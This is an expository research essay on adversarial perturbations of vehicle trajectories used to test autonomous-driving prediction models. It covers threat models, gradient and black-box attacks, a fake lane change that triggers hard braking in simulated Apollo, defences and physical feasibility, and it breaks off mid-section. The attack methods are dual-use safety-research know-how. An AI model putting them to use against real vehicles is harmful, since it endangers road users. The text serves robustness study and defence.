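# Whether L-infinity-bounded perturbations of driving trajectories are a realistic threat model for autonomous vehicle safety

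## How automated vehicles use the trajectories of other road users

Automated vehicles plan their motion around forecasts of where other road users will be in the next few seconds. They base these forecasts on each road user's trajectory, the sequence of positions it has occupied at fixed time steps. To test how a driving system copes with bad cases, researchers take the recorded trajectory of a nearby vehicle and search for the small shifts in its positions that do the most harm. They commonly allow no position to move by more than a fixed distance, often about one metre. This limit on the largest single deviation is called an L-infinity bound. Whether real attackers, ordinary drivers or faulty sensors produce deviations that fit such a bound is an open question.

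### From sensors to steering

The automated vehicle under test, called the ego vehicle, uses cameras and lidar (laser scanning that measures distance) to register a car in the lane to its right many times a second. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a fleet whose lidars spin ten times a second while seven cameras record at twenty frames a second. A detection network turns the sensor data into boxes, one per object, each with a position, heading and size. Tracking software then links the boxes that belong to the same car over time. The resulting track gives the car's position, speed and heading at each time step.

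The prediction module receives the track and returns the car's probable future positions. In the Argoverse 2 forecasting data, it gets five seconds of history (50 points) and predicts the next six seconds (60 points). The planner uses these predictions for all the surrounding objects, together with the map and the route, to compute a path for the ego vehicle. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator called nuPlan, in which the planner may output any sequence of positions and headings, and the controller has to turn it into motion that a car can perform.

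Public datasets most commonly record trajectories at 10 steps per second (10 Hz). Wilson and colleagues list the Waymo, Lyft and Argoverse datasets at 10 Hz, Yandex's at 5 Hz and nuScenes at 2 Hz. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) moves 2 m between steps in the Waymo data and 10 m in nuScenes.

Some systems do not separate these modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a move toward systems trained as a whole, from sensor data to planned path. Many of them still represent objects and their motion internally, but they may have no explicit list of past positions for an attacker to alter. Another car can still affect such a system by physically driving an odd trajectory, which the system detects through its cameras and lidar.

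### Trajectories and prediction error

A trajectory is the sequence s₁, s₂, …, sₙ of the car's states at successive time steps. Each state contains a position and, if the data include them, a speed and a heading. The nominal trajectory is the unperturbed version from the recording or from an ordinary simulation run.

Researchers mostly score predictions with two numbers. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over all future steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Suppose the car in the next lane drives straight ahead at 20 m/s and its position is sampled at 2 Hz, so its true positions at the next three steps are 10, 20 and 30 m ahead. The prediction gets these forward distances right but is off sideways, toward the ego vehicle, by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8 m. The ADE is (0.3 + 0.9 + 1.8) / 3 = 1.0 m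 and the FDE is 1.8 m.

A prediction that drifts away from the ego vehicle has the same average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE) as one that drifts toward it by the same amounts, although the planner can probably ignore the drift away. For this reason, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, also measured the average deviation to the left, to the right, forward and backward. They assumed that the ego vehicle is likely to change its decision when the average deviation reaches half a lane width, about 1.85 m in their data.

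Predicted trajectories are off by metres even when nobody perturbs the input. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) reports an average displacement error (ADE) of 3.11 m and a final displacement error (FDE) of 8.25 m over six seconds for a small recurrent network trained on Argoverse 2 without maps or neighbouring vehicles. With one observation per second instead of ten, the errors rose to 3.75 m and 9.49 m. Assuming constant velocity gave an ADE of 4.40 m at the full rate.

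The constant-velocity method also shows why a small change to the past can greatly change the predicted future. It computes velocity from the last two observed positions. At 10 Hz these are a tenth of a second apart, so a sideways shift of 10 cm in the last position adds a sideways velocity of 1 m/s, and after six seconds the prediction is about 6 m off. Learned models are less crude, though not always by much. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their three models, FQA, relied mainly on the last two positions. Shifts to the earlier positions therefore had little effect on it, so on two of the three datasets it had smaller errors under attack than Trajectron++, a more elaborate model.

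### Open-loop, closed-loop and replay tests

In an open-loop test, researchers compare the planner's output with what a human driver did in the recording, and the ego vehicle never follows the plan. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the ego vehicle along the start of the plan, then the planner computes a new plan from the new situation, and this repeats until the scene ends. Karnchanachari and colleagues scored four planners both ways, on a scale from 0 to 1.

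| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (straight line, constant speed) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM (follows the lane, keeps its distance) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster (neural network) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver (neural network) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver is by far the best imitator of human drivers, but the IDM planner, which is essentially adaptive cruise control, beats it in closed-loop tests, where a planner's actions affect what happens next. The reactive traffic in these tests follows nearly the same rule as the IDM planner, which may inflate that planner's score, but it also leads in replayed traffic. According to Guan and colleagues, the main reason for such reversals is that an open-loop test puts the planner only in situations that a competent human got into, whereas a closed-loop test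 makes it deal with the results of its own earlier errors. Newer systems have the same problem. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that further training slightly raised the open-loop score of a planner called Qwen-Drive but cut its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 0.766 to 0.408, while collisions rose from 13 to 57.

A closed-loop test also needs a rule for how other road users move. The simplest is replay, in which other vehicles repeat their recorded trajectories whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human did not, the car behind may hit it, and *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of the simulator, names this as a known source of false failures. Reactive traffic avoids this problem by having simulated vehicles keep their distance, but it introduces other distortions. In *CaRL* (2025), a replay of the human driver's own route scored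 93.5 out of 100 among replayed vehicles and 80.3 among reactive ones, because the human had been responding to the real traffic and the reactive vehicles behaved differently.

Researchers still use replay partly because it is reproducible. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive vehicles for training but replayed ones for testing, because reactive ones would make it hard to separate the ego vehicle's performance from the quality of the traffic model. In tests with perturbed trajectories, researchers choose the trajectory of one road vehicle, the adversarial vehicle, to make the ego vehicle fail. If they compute that trajectory in advance, the adversarial vehicle is in effect a replayed vehicle with an altered recording, and it does not brake or swerve for the ego vehicle.

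### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Recordings of driving contain few dangerous moments, and varying them at random produces few more. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Testers can instead search for failures deliberately. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which an image classifier mislabels. In trajectory prediction, the input is the track of another road user, such as a car in the next lane, and the change is a small shift of each past position.

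The standard way to find the worst shifts is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by fixing a set S of permitted perturbations, which defines the adversary's power. The search then repeats one update:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here xᵏ is the perturbed input after k rounds, L is the model's error (its loss), and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each input number to raise the error. The algorithm moves each number a distance α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns the result to the nearest permitted point. Suppose the limit is 1 m and α is 0.3 m. If, at one time step, the search has shifted the car's position 0.9 m to the left and the gradient points further left, the update gives 1.2 m and the projection cuts it back to 1.0 m. At another time step,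 a shift of 0.2 m grows to 0.5 m, which the projection leaves unchanged because it is within the limit.

Zhang and colleagues ran up to 100 rounds of a modified version. When a perturbation broke a constraint, they scaled all of it down by a single factor until the trajectory complied. In the example above, the shift of 1.2 m would shrink to 1.0 m and the shift of 0.5 m to about 0.42 m. Scaling can enforce limits on speed and acceleration as well as on distance, but a violation at one time step weakens the perturbation at all the others. Even so, the attack raised the ADE by 167% and the FDE by 150% on average across their models and datasets.

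This kind of search does not prove that it has found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points for several images and kept arriving at similar errors. That is reassuring for image classifiers but at most suggestive for trajectories. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong attack may need thousands of rounds to estimate a model's robustness accurately.

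A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, which are needed to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Zhang and colleagues built a black-box attack using particle swarm optimisation, in which ten candidate perturbations move through the permitted set toward the best one found so far. On the Apolloscape data (urban driving at 2 Hz), it did about as well as the white-box version. They attribute this to the small size of the problem, which involves only a handful of positions on a plane under tight constraints. An attacker may not need to query the target at all, since about 90% of the perturbations Zhang and colleagues computed for one model also increased the error of another.

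In one of their cases, a car drives alongside the ego vehicle in the next lane, and its path is initially predicted accurately, with a sideways error of 0.18 m. The researchers then allowed shifts of up to 0.5 m in the car's trajectory over three seconds, and the average predicted deviation to the left grew to 1.27 m. That is well under their threshold of half a lane, but the predicted path now crossed the ego vehicle's own, as if the car were changing lanes. Under the planning logic of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the ego vehicle would respond by braking at 12 m/s², which exceeds the software's configured maximum for normal driving and risks a rear-end collision. The team also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

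### Threat models and the need for a limit

A result like this depends on the threat model, which states what the researchers let the adversary do. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the adversary aims to maximise the prediction error or to provoke unsafe driving. The adversary knows the prediction model's parameters, or can at least query the model, and must forecast the surrounding traffic for the few seconds of the attack. It drives one vehicle near the ego vehicle, exactly following a computed trajectory that stays within limits on speed, acceleration and distance from the nominal trajectory.

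Carlini and colleagues say a threat model is needed even when nobody expects an attack and the purpose is only to learn how badly a system can fail. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots and vehicles, adds that success rates under different threat models are not comparable.

The adversary's capabilities cause most of the difficulty. An adversary who may put the car anywhere can put it directly in front of the ego vehicle, and no driving system passes that test. The adversary therefore needs a limit, and its size has a large effect on the results. Zhang and colleagues measured deviations in attacked predictions on the Apolloscape dataset. With shifts of up to 1 m, 53.6% of the deviations exceeded half a lane width, compared with 27% for shifts of up to 0.2 m. Neither percentage is much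 use to an engineer who doesn't know whether anything on a real road deviates from normal driving in the way the limit permits. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds, which include the L-infinity bound, are an imperfect match for real threats, but defend them as precise enough to work with. The dispute is over whether the limit should be a fixed distance at every time step. Researchers could instead limit how hard the adversarial vehicle accelerates, or how far its driving departs from human driving.

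## What the per-step bound allows

Researchers who let an adversarial vehicle deviate by up to one metre at every time step apply this limit differently. Some measure the metre in a straight line, others along each coordinate axis. Some shift only the positions the ego vehicle has already observed, while others also shift future ones. The most important difference is whether they limit the distance from the nominal position or the change from one step to the next, because this determines whether the adversarial vehicle can leave its lane.

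### The bound in symbols

Let pₜ = (xₜ, yₜ) be the nominal position of the adversarial vehicle at time step t, and let δₜ be the shift that the researchers add to it. The perturbed position is pₜ + δₜ, and the per-step bound requires

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every time step t.

The per-step bound is an L-infinity bound, so it restricts only the largest shift. Shifting all six positions of a short track by 1 m counts the same as shifting one of them by 1 m. A 1 m limit on the average shift would instead allow the car to be 6 m off at one position if it matched the recording at the other five.

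The bars in the formula stand for a distance, which can be measured in two ways. With Euclidean distance, √(δx² + δy²), the permitted positions at each step form a disc of radius ε. Limiting δx and δy separately gives a square with sides of 2ε. Its corners lie √2 · ε from the centre, so a nominal limit of 1 m allows a displacement of up to 1.41 m.

Whether those extra 41 cm matter depends on how the square is aligned with the road. If one axis runs along the lane, the car can still move only 1 m sideways, and the corners add a metre forward or backward. If the axes follow a map grid and the road runs diagonally across it, a corner points at the next lane and the car can move 1.41 m sideways. A car with 1 m to spare on each side would then end up 41 cm over the line. The same test would therefore be harder on a road running north-east than on one running north.

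Papers are often vague about which norm they use. Zhang and colleagues set a "maximum deviation" of 1 m for each position without naming a norm. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) states the Euclidean version explicitly. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypercube (the square extended to all time steps at once) as an example of a permitted set.

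### Past and future positions

Zhang and colleagues shift only the observed past, since that is what the prediction model receives, and compare its prediction with the car's recorded future. On a track with two positions per second, the car may be 1 m to the left of its recorded position at the last observed step and has to be back on its recorded trajectory half a second later. To avoid an abrupt join, they include three unperturbed positions on either side of the shifted ones when they check speed and acceleration.

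Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues object that the perturbed past can make the recorded future impossible. In their example, a car intends to turn left across the ego vehicle's path and adjusts its approach so that the ego vehicle predicts it will drive straight on. If the adjustment leaves the car unable to make the turn, it will drive straight on, and the test will count a correct prediction as a large error.

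Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues therefore perturb the adversarial vehicle's future trajectory as well as its past, keeping the future within 0.9 m of the nominal path regardless of timing. The bounds then restrict where the vehicle actually goes, including whether it can hit anything, as well as how its past motion can mislead the ego vehicle. Perturbing the future allows an attack in which the adversarial vehicle drives into the ego vehicle while the prediction shows it passing safely.

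### Deviation and change per step

Suppose a researcher limits the change in the shift between consecutive steps instead of the shift itself:

‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ η at every time step t.

With η = 0.1 m and ten steps per second, the car can drift sideways from its nominal trajectory at 1 m/s. After 3.7 seconds it is 3.7 m off, the full width of an urban lane in the datasets Zhang and colleagues used, so it has changed lanes without exceeding the 10 cm limit. Under a per-step bound of 1 m on deviation from the nominal trajectory, the same drift has to stop after ten steps, with the car still in its lane.

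The per-step bound also allows the car to be 1 m to the left of its original path at one step and 1 m to the right at the next. At ten steps per second, that is a sideways speed of 20 m/s, which no car can reach. At two steps per second, it is 4 m/s. The same ε therefore permits more violent motion when the trajectory is sampled more often, unless the researchers also limit speed and acceleration.

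A limit on the deviation rules out an ordinary lane change but allows impossible jumps, while a limit on the change per step allows the lane change and rules out the jumps. The phrase "small perturbations at every time step" could describe either limit. The two are easy to confuse in closed-loop tests, where the simulator may recompute the adversarial vehicle's nominal trajectory from its current position. A bound on the distance from that updated trajectory no longer keeps the car close to the original one, so small deviations can add up to a lane change.

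### Where the one metre comes from

Zhang and colleagues derive their figure from the size of lanes and cars. Urban lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has

(3.7 − 1.7) / 2 = 1.0 m

on each side. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues assume a lane of 3.5 m and the same car, which gives (3.5 − 1.7) / 2 = 0.9 m.

The calculation holds only if the car starts in the centre of the lane and points straight along it. A car recorded 0.4 m left of centre crosses the line by 0.4 m if it moves another metre to the left. The margin also shrinks quickly in narrower lanes. A van 2 m wide in a 3 m lane has 0.5 m on each side. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) allow a deviation of 1 m in their experiments, but they say that moving 0.3 m sideways is enough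 to enter the next lane on local roads in the United States, so the bound would not keep a car in its lane there.

The derivation also applies only to sideways movement. Lane width doesn't justify a one-metre limit forward or backward, but researchers use one because a disc or a square is simpler to handle than a separate limit for each direction.

Zhang and colleagues use the bound because it preserves the original driving behaviour, which excludes reckless driving, and because the attacker can choose its size to control how inconspicuous the attack is. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) add another reason to preserve behaviour. If the car's past trajectory changes a lot, a changed prediction may be the correct response to the car's new behaviour, so the experiment no longer isolates a flaw in the model. This is a good reason to use a bound when studying prediction models, but it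 does not show that a hostile driver would stay within one.

The argument that the bound keeps perturbations inconspicuous is weaker. The ego vehicle observes only the trajectory that the other car drives, so it cannot measure how far that trajectory deviates from the nominal one. It can detect odd motion, but a trajectory that stays within 20 cm of the recording may look odder than one that drifts smoothly by a metre. Zhang and colleagues' own detector for adversarial trajectories measures how much the acceleration varies, not the distance from a nominal position.

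### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested three open-source prediction models that were among the best at the time. GRIP++ represents nearby vehicles as a graph and uses their positions and headings. FQA is a recurrent network that uses only positions. Trajectron++ adds physical quantities such as velocity and can also use a map. All three date from 2019 or 2020, so the results describe that generation of models, not the predictors in vehicles today.

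The team trained the models on three datasets. Apolloscape and nuScenes contain urban driving at two positions per second, and NGSIM contains highway driving at five. The models predicted three seconds ahead on Apolloscape, five on NGSIM and six on nuScenes. Only nuScenes has the maps that Trajectron++ can use, so there were ten combinations of model and data. For each of 100 randomly chosen scenes per dataset, the team ran six separate searches, for the largest average error, the largest final error, and the largest deviation to the left, right, front and rear.

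The perturbed trajectory also had to stay within limits on speed, on acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and on how quickly each acceleration changes. Zhang and colleagues set these limits at three standard deviations from the mean of each dataset, so they vary widely between datasets. The maximum acceleration along the direction of travel is 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape, 2.6 m/s² for nuScenes and 1.5 m/s² for NGSIM. The sideways limits are 1.9, 0.9 and 0.6 m/s², respectively.

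In theory, these extra limits restrict the adversary more than the 1 m bound does whenever the motion is jagged. Moving a single position sideways by a distance A, while its neighbours stay in line, requires an acceleration of 2A/Δt², where Δt is the time between steps. At two steps per second, a 1 m shift would need 8 m/s², while the Apolloscape limit of 1.9 m/s² allows a shift of only about 0.24 m. The adversary can use the full metre only by drifting gradually. However, later experiments found that limits taken from dataset statistics can still allow trajectories that no car could drive, as the next section discusses.

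The single factor by which the researchers scaled down a perturbation that broke a limit is the largest θ between 0 and 1 for which

H + θΔ

satisfies all the limits. Here H is the recorded history and Δ the complete set of shifts. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, later gave each time step its own factor, which lets the other shifts keep their full size. Cao and colleagues turned the distance limit into a penalty, so that the search can exceed it at a price.

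The table shows the average displacement error (ADE) in metres before and after the white-box attack, when the attacker targets a single prediction.

| Model | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

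ADE rose by 167% on average and final displacement error (FDE) by 150%, but the increase in ADE ranged from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to more than 440% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. The errors under attack varied much less, from 5.6 to 9.6 m. The largest percentage increases occurred in the models that were most accurate before the attack, so percentage increase is a poor way to rank models by robustness. The map roughly halved the normal error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes but cut its error under attack by only 22%.

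Attacks aimed in a particular direction moved the prediction by an average of 2.03 m sideways or 3.84 m lengthwise. The deviation exceeded half a lane width (1.85 m) in 62.2% of cases.

Removing half or all of the other vehicles from the Apolloscape scenes barely changed the error under attack. This helps an attacker, who has to plan the trajectory without knowing what the surrounding traffic will do. In a test on 75 scenes, the attack kept 95% of its effect when the researchers replaced the other vehicles' true movements with predicted ones. The car's own manoeuvre had a larger effect on the error. Scenes with an average acceleration above 1 m/s², such as turns and stops at junctions, had 31% higher errors without an attack and 20% higher errors with one.

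### Smaller bounds and longer attacks

The researchers varied the size of the bound and the length of the attack on Apolloscape, averaging over the three models.

| Attack | ADE | FDE | Sideways deviation | Deviations above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m, one prediction | +239% | +206% | 2.49 m | 53.6% |
| Up to 0.2 m, one prediction | +86% | +80% | 1.31 m | 27% |
| Up to 1 m, all predictions for 3 s | +142% | +127% | 0.95 m | 22% |

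Cutting the bound to a fifth reduced the sideways deviation by only about half. Much of that deviation therefore comes from the first 20 cm of perturbation, so choosing a limit of 0.9 m instead of 1 m is unlikely to change the conclusion for these models.

The size of the bound can matter even less than that, and much less than which model is attacked. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ on recordings from German roundabouts. They perturbed a car's acceleration and steering while keeping it within a set distance of its original trajectory. The model's ADE rose from 0.12 m to 4.99 m with a limit of 0.25 m, and to 6.34 m with a limit of 1 m. Under the same limits, the ADE of a second model, ADAPT, rose only from 0.54 m to 0.66 m and 0.75 m.

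The last row of the table is the most relevant to driving. A prediction model runs again at every step, so the ego vehicle can correct a single bad prediction half a second later. An attacker who wants to cause an accident will usually have to mislead several predictions in a row. This is harder because consecutive predictions share most of their input positions, and the attacker cannot shift the same position differently for each prediction. Over three seconds, the average sideways deviation fell to 0.95 m, about half the researchers' threshold for a likely effect on the ego vehicle. The headline increase of 167% comes from the easier attack on a single prediction.

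### Attacks without access to the model

The black-box attack that rivalled the white-box version on Apolloscape used larger perturbations overall. Both produced trajectories whose acceleration varied a lot.

Most perturbations designed for one prediction model also worked on another, but the increase in error was often small. Zhang and colleagues scored transfer as the error on the new model divided by the error on the model that the attack was designed for, averaged over the six goals. Perturbations designed for the other two models scored 61% and 65% on FQA, about 40% on GRIP++ and about 16% on Trajectron++. The score includes error that the new model makes without any attack, so it overstates the perturbations' effect. An attacker who doesn't know which model the ego vehicle uses can probably disturb its predictions, but cannot count on a particular result.

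### Smoothing and detection

Zhang and colleagues tried several defences and assumed that the attacker knew about each of them.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations and smoothing during training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every observed trajectory | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious trajectories | −12% | +6% |

The smoothing replaces each position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. The researchers flag a trajectory as suspicious if its acceleration varies by more than a threshold. This detector caught 88% of adversarial trajectories but also flagged 27% of normal ones. The researchers take the overlap as a sign that adversarial trajectories could occur naturally, but it may equally mean that recorded tracks are too coarse or noisy for this measure to separate good driving from bad.

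Jiao and colleagues later tested the same kind of smoothing on another model, LaneGCN, using ten positions per second from the first Argoverse dataset. It reduced the ADE under attack from 5.17 m to 4.32 m but raised the normal error from 1.43 m to 1.68 m. Their own method trains the model on adversarial trajectories and on labels for manoeuvres such as lane changes. It reduced the error under attack to 3.51 m, with a normal error of 1.75 m. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues averaged 20 predictions from randomly disturbed copies of the input. In their best setting for Trajectron++ on roundabouts under the 1 m limit, this cut the error from 6.34 m to 0.93 m but raised the error without an attack from 0.12 m to 0.50 m. Each of these defences made predictions less accurate in normal traffic, which is nearly all that a vehicle meets, but a defence doesn't always have this effect. For ADAPT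 on the same roundabouts, averaging over small disturbances of the car's acceleration and steering lowered the error both under the 1 m attack (from 0.75 m to 0.57 m) and without an attack (from 0.54 m to 0.49 m).

### From prediction errors to braking

Zhang and colleagues also traced individual scenes through to the planner to see how the ego vehicle would respond, which errors in metres do not show. In the fake lane change that called for braking at 12 m/s², defences applied in training reduced the predicted leftward deviation from 1.27 m to 0.91 m. The predicted path still crossed the ego vehicle's, but braking at 6 m/s² was enough.

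In another scene, with a bound of 1 m, the car really was moving into the ego vehicle's lane. Perturbing its trajectory made the model predict that it would continue straight ahead, and the ego vehicle recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds later. Smoothing did not help, because the perturbed trajectory was already smooth for most of that time. In a third scene, the car was driving about 10 m in front of the ego vehicle at nearly constant speed. Small changes of speed made the model predict that the car would slow down, and the average deviation to the rear grew from 0.22 m to 2.99 m. Smoothing worked well in this scene because it evened out the changes of speed.

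The 12 m/s² figure is calculated from Apollo's planning rules, so the team's reproduction of a fake lane change in the LGSVL driving simulator is separate evidence. Apollo 6.0 has its own prediction model, which uses two seconds of history at ten positions per second. In the simulation, Apollo predicted that the other car would cut in and braked, which the team's project page, *Prediction-ADV*, describes as a hard brake. The experiment shows that the effect extends beyond research models, at least in simulation. No one drove the trajectory on a road, and the simulation did not test what happens when a human or a controller follows the computed path imperfectly.

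### Later use of the bound

Tan and colleagues adopted the 1 m limit, the lane-width argument and the statistical limits on speed and acceleration for a more ambitious attack, in which the adversary chooses the trajectory that the model should predict. On Apolloscape, the trajectories chosen for GRIP++ were on average 2.4 m from the true future trajectories, and the attacked predictions came within 0.14 m of the chosen ones. Perturbations of up to 1 m were therefore enough to control that model's predictions quite closely.

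Jiao and colleagues applied the same 1 m limit to data with ten positions per second, where it permits faster jumps than in data with two. *SA-Attack* (2024) takes both the limit and its justification from earlier work, then fits a drivable path to the perturbed positions. By 2026, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues were testing 1 m as the largest of three limits, alongside 0.25 and 0.5 m.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed limit in *DTP-Attack* because, they argue, highways and urban junctions need different limits. They first choose how wrong the prediction should be, for instance 2 m to the side, and then search for the trajectory closest to the original that causes that error. Between 41% and 81% of their attempts to fake a manoeuvre succeeded, with the lowest rate for the model that used a map. They report perturbation size as a mean squared error of at most 0.45. Because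 this is an average over the trajectory, single positions may have moved considerably farther.

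## Whether a car can drive the perturbed trajectory

The per-step bound limits where the adversarial vehicle can be at each moment, but not how it moves between positions. A real car can change its motion only as fast as its tyres, engine and steering allow. A trajectory that meets those limits is dynamically feasible, and many trajectories within 1 m of a recording are not. Zhang and colleagues added limits on speed and acceleration for this reason. Later researchers found that these limits still allowed trajectories no car could drive, and replaced them with a model of how a car moves. They disagree about how much harm an attack can do if every trajectory must be drivable.

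### Zigzags and weaves

Suppose a car is driving straight ahead, and the researchers shift its position by ε to the left at one step, by ε to the right at the next, and so on. Three consecutive sideways positions are enough to estimate its sideways acceleration:

a = (yₜ₊₁ − 2yₜ + yₜ₋₁) / Δt²

Here Δt is the time between steps. For positions of +ε, −ε and +ε, the formula gives 4ε/Δt². A typical car on dry asphalt can reach roughly 8 m/s² before its tyres slide, so the table also gives the largest zigzag possible under that limit.

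| Positions per second | Acceleration needed for a 1 m zigzag | Largest zigzag at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 m/s² | 0.50 m |
| 5 | 100 m/s² | 0.08 m |
| 10 | 400 m/s² | 0.02 m |

At ten steps per second, the acceleration limit restricts a zigzag perturbation to about 2 cm, one-fiftieth of the 1 m bound. The formula also understates the acceleration needed because it averages over two steps. A car that kept up the zigzag would need about twice as much at its peak. A check on sparsely sampled positions can therefore approve a trajectory that no car could drive.

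The same thing happens along the direction of travel. At ten steps per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m between steps. If the researchers shift it 1 m forward at one step, 1 m back at the next and 1 m forward again at the third, it covers no distance in the first tenth of a second and 4 m in the second. Its implied speed jumps from 0 to 40 m/s, even though it is never more than 1 m from its recorded position.

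Now suppose the car weaves smoothly between 1 m left and 1 m right of its path, completing a full cycle every 4 seconds. A weave with amplitude ε and period T needs a peak acceleration of ε(2π/T)², here about 2.5 m/s². An ordinary driver could do this, and the required acceleration doesn't depend on how often the dataset samples the position. At 8 m/s², the car could complete a cycle every 2.2 seconds.

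The 1 m bound allows both the weave and the zigzag. A search that only maximises prediction error will often produce something like the zigzag, because jumps between the last few positions distort the velocity that prediction models infer.

Whether a car can drive the perturbed trajectory also depends on its speed. A car moving at 3 m/s covers 12 m in 4 seconds, and weaving 1 m to each side over that distance requires a turning radius of about 3.6 m, which is tighter than ordinary cars can manage. A parked car cannot move sideways, yet the bound allows researchers to shift it by a metre.

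### Perturbing acceleration and curvature

AdvDO, an attack by Cao and colleagues, avoids impossible jumps by perturbing what a driver controls. It changes the car's acceleration a and the curvature κ of its path at each step, then computes the positions from them. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so a circle of 5 m radius has a curvature of 0.2 per metre.

To turn these controls into positions, they use a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. *TPK* (2025), a paper on making predicted trajectories physically plausible, describes this as a common simplification that balances accuracy and simplicity. With speed v and heading θ, the model is

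vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ κₜ Δt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ cos θₜ Δt

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + vₜ sin θₜ Δt

The researchers run the equations backward to recover the controls from a recorded trajectory, perturb the controls, then run the equations forward to get the perturbed trajectory. Each change of steering affects all later positions, so the car can no longer jump left at one step and right at the next. If a car at 15 m/s increases the curvature of its path by 0.005 per metre for one second, it ends up about 0.6 m to the side. It is still moving away from its old path at 1.1 m/s, so it has to steer back before it can return.

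This linkage makes the distance bound harder to enforce, because each position now depends on every earlier control. Cao and colleagues penalize deviations over 1 m. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use a stricter penalty of −ln(d_max − d), which grows without bound as d, the distance from the nominal position, approaches the limit d_max. If an update would still exceed the limit, they halve its size until it no longer does.

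A bicycle model of this kind leaves out tyre grip, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that a car can drive the trajectory. A car's sideways acceleration is v²κ, where v is speed and κ is curvature, so it rises with the square of speed. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues allow changes in curvature of up to 0.05 per metre. At 15 m/s, a change that large would require 11 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is more than most road tyres can provide. They tested cars turning at a junction, where the average curvature stayed near 0.006 per metre, so leaving out tyre grip probably made little difference. On a motorway, they would also need to limit v²κ.

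### Limits taken from dataset statistics

Cao and colleagues argue that the dataset statistics Zhang and colleagues used to set their limits are too coarse. They point out that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. This example is weaker than it looks, because the three-standard-deviation rule set the nuScenes limit at only 2.6 m/s² along the direction of travel.

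Cao and colleagues also argue that the original attack should have limited curvature, which follows directly from the steering angle, instead of sideways acceleration. This criticism seems stronger, because a limit on sideways acceleration does little to restrict how sharply a slow car can turn. The nuScenes limit of 0.9 m/s² would let a car moving at 1 m/s turn with a radius of 1.1 m, while real cars need about 5 m. In one of their examples, the original attack makes a car turn by nearly 90 degrees within a very short distance.

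Recovering the controls from nuScenes takes some care because the dataset has only two positions per second. A driver can brake and release the pedal within half a second and hardly change the recorded positions. Cao and colleagues therefore reconstruct a denser trajectory first. They draw straight lines between the recorded positions, compute the controls, and adjust them until the trajectory passes close to the recorded positions and stays within fixed limits for a real vehicle. The attack starts from this reconstruction and maximises the prediction error, with penalties for leaving the 1 m tolerance, exceeding the vehicle limits and driving too close to other cars.

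They ran one version of the attack that fixes the car's state at the start of the observed history and lets everything afterwards change, and another that fixes its current state, where the history ends and the prediction begins. They compared both with the position attack of Zhang and colleagues, using its original limits and then corrected ones that include a limit on curvature. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) in metres over 150 nuScenes scenes. AgentFormer is a 2021 prediction model in which each vehicle's state at one time can directly influence the others' states at later times.

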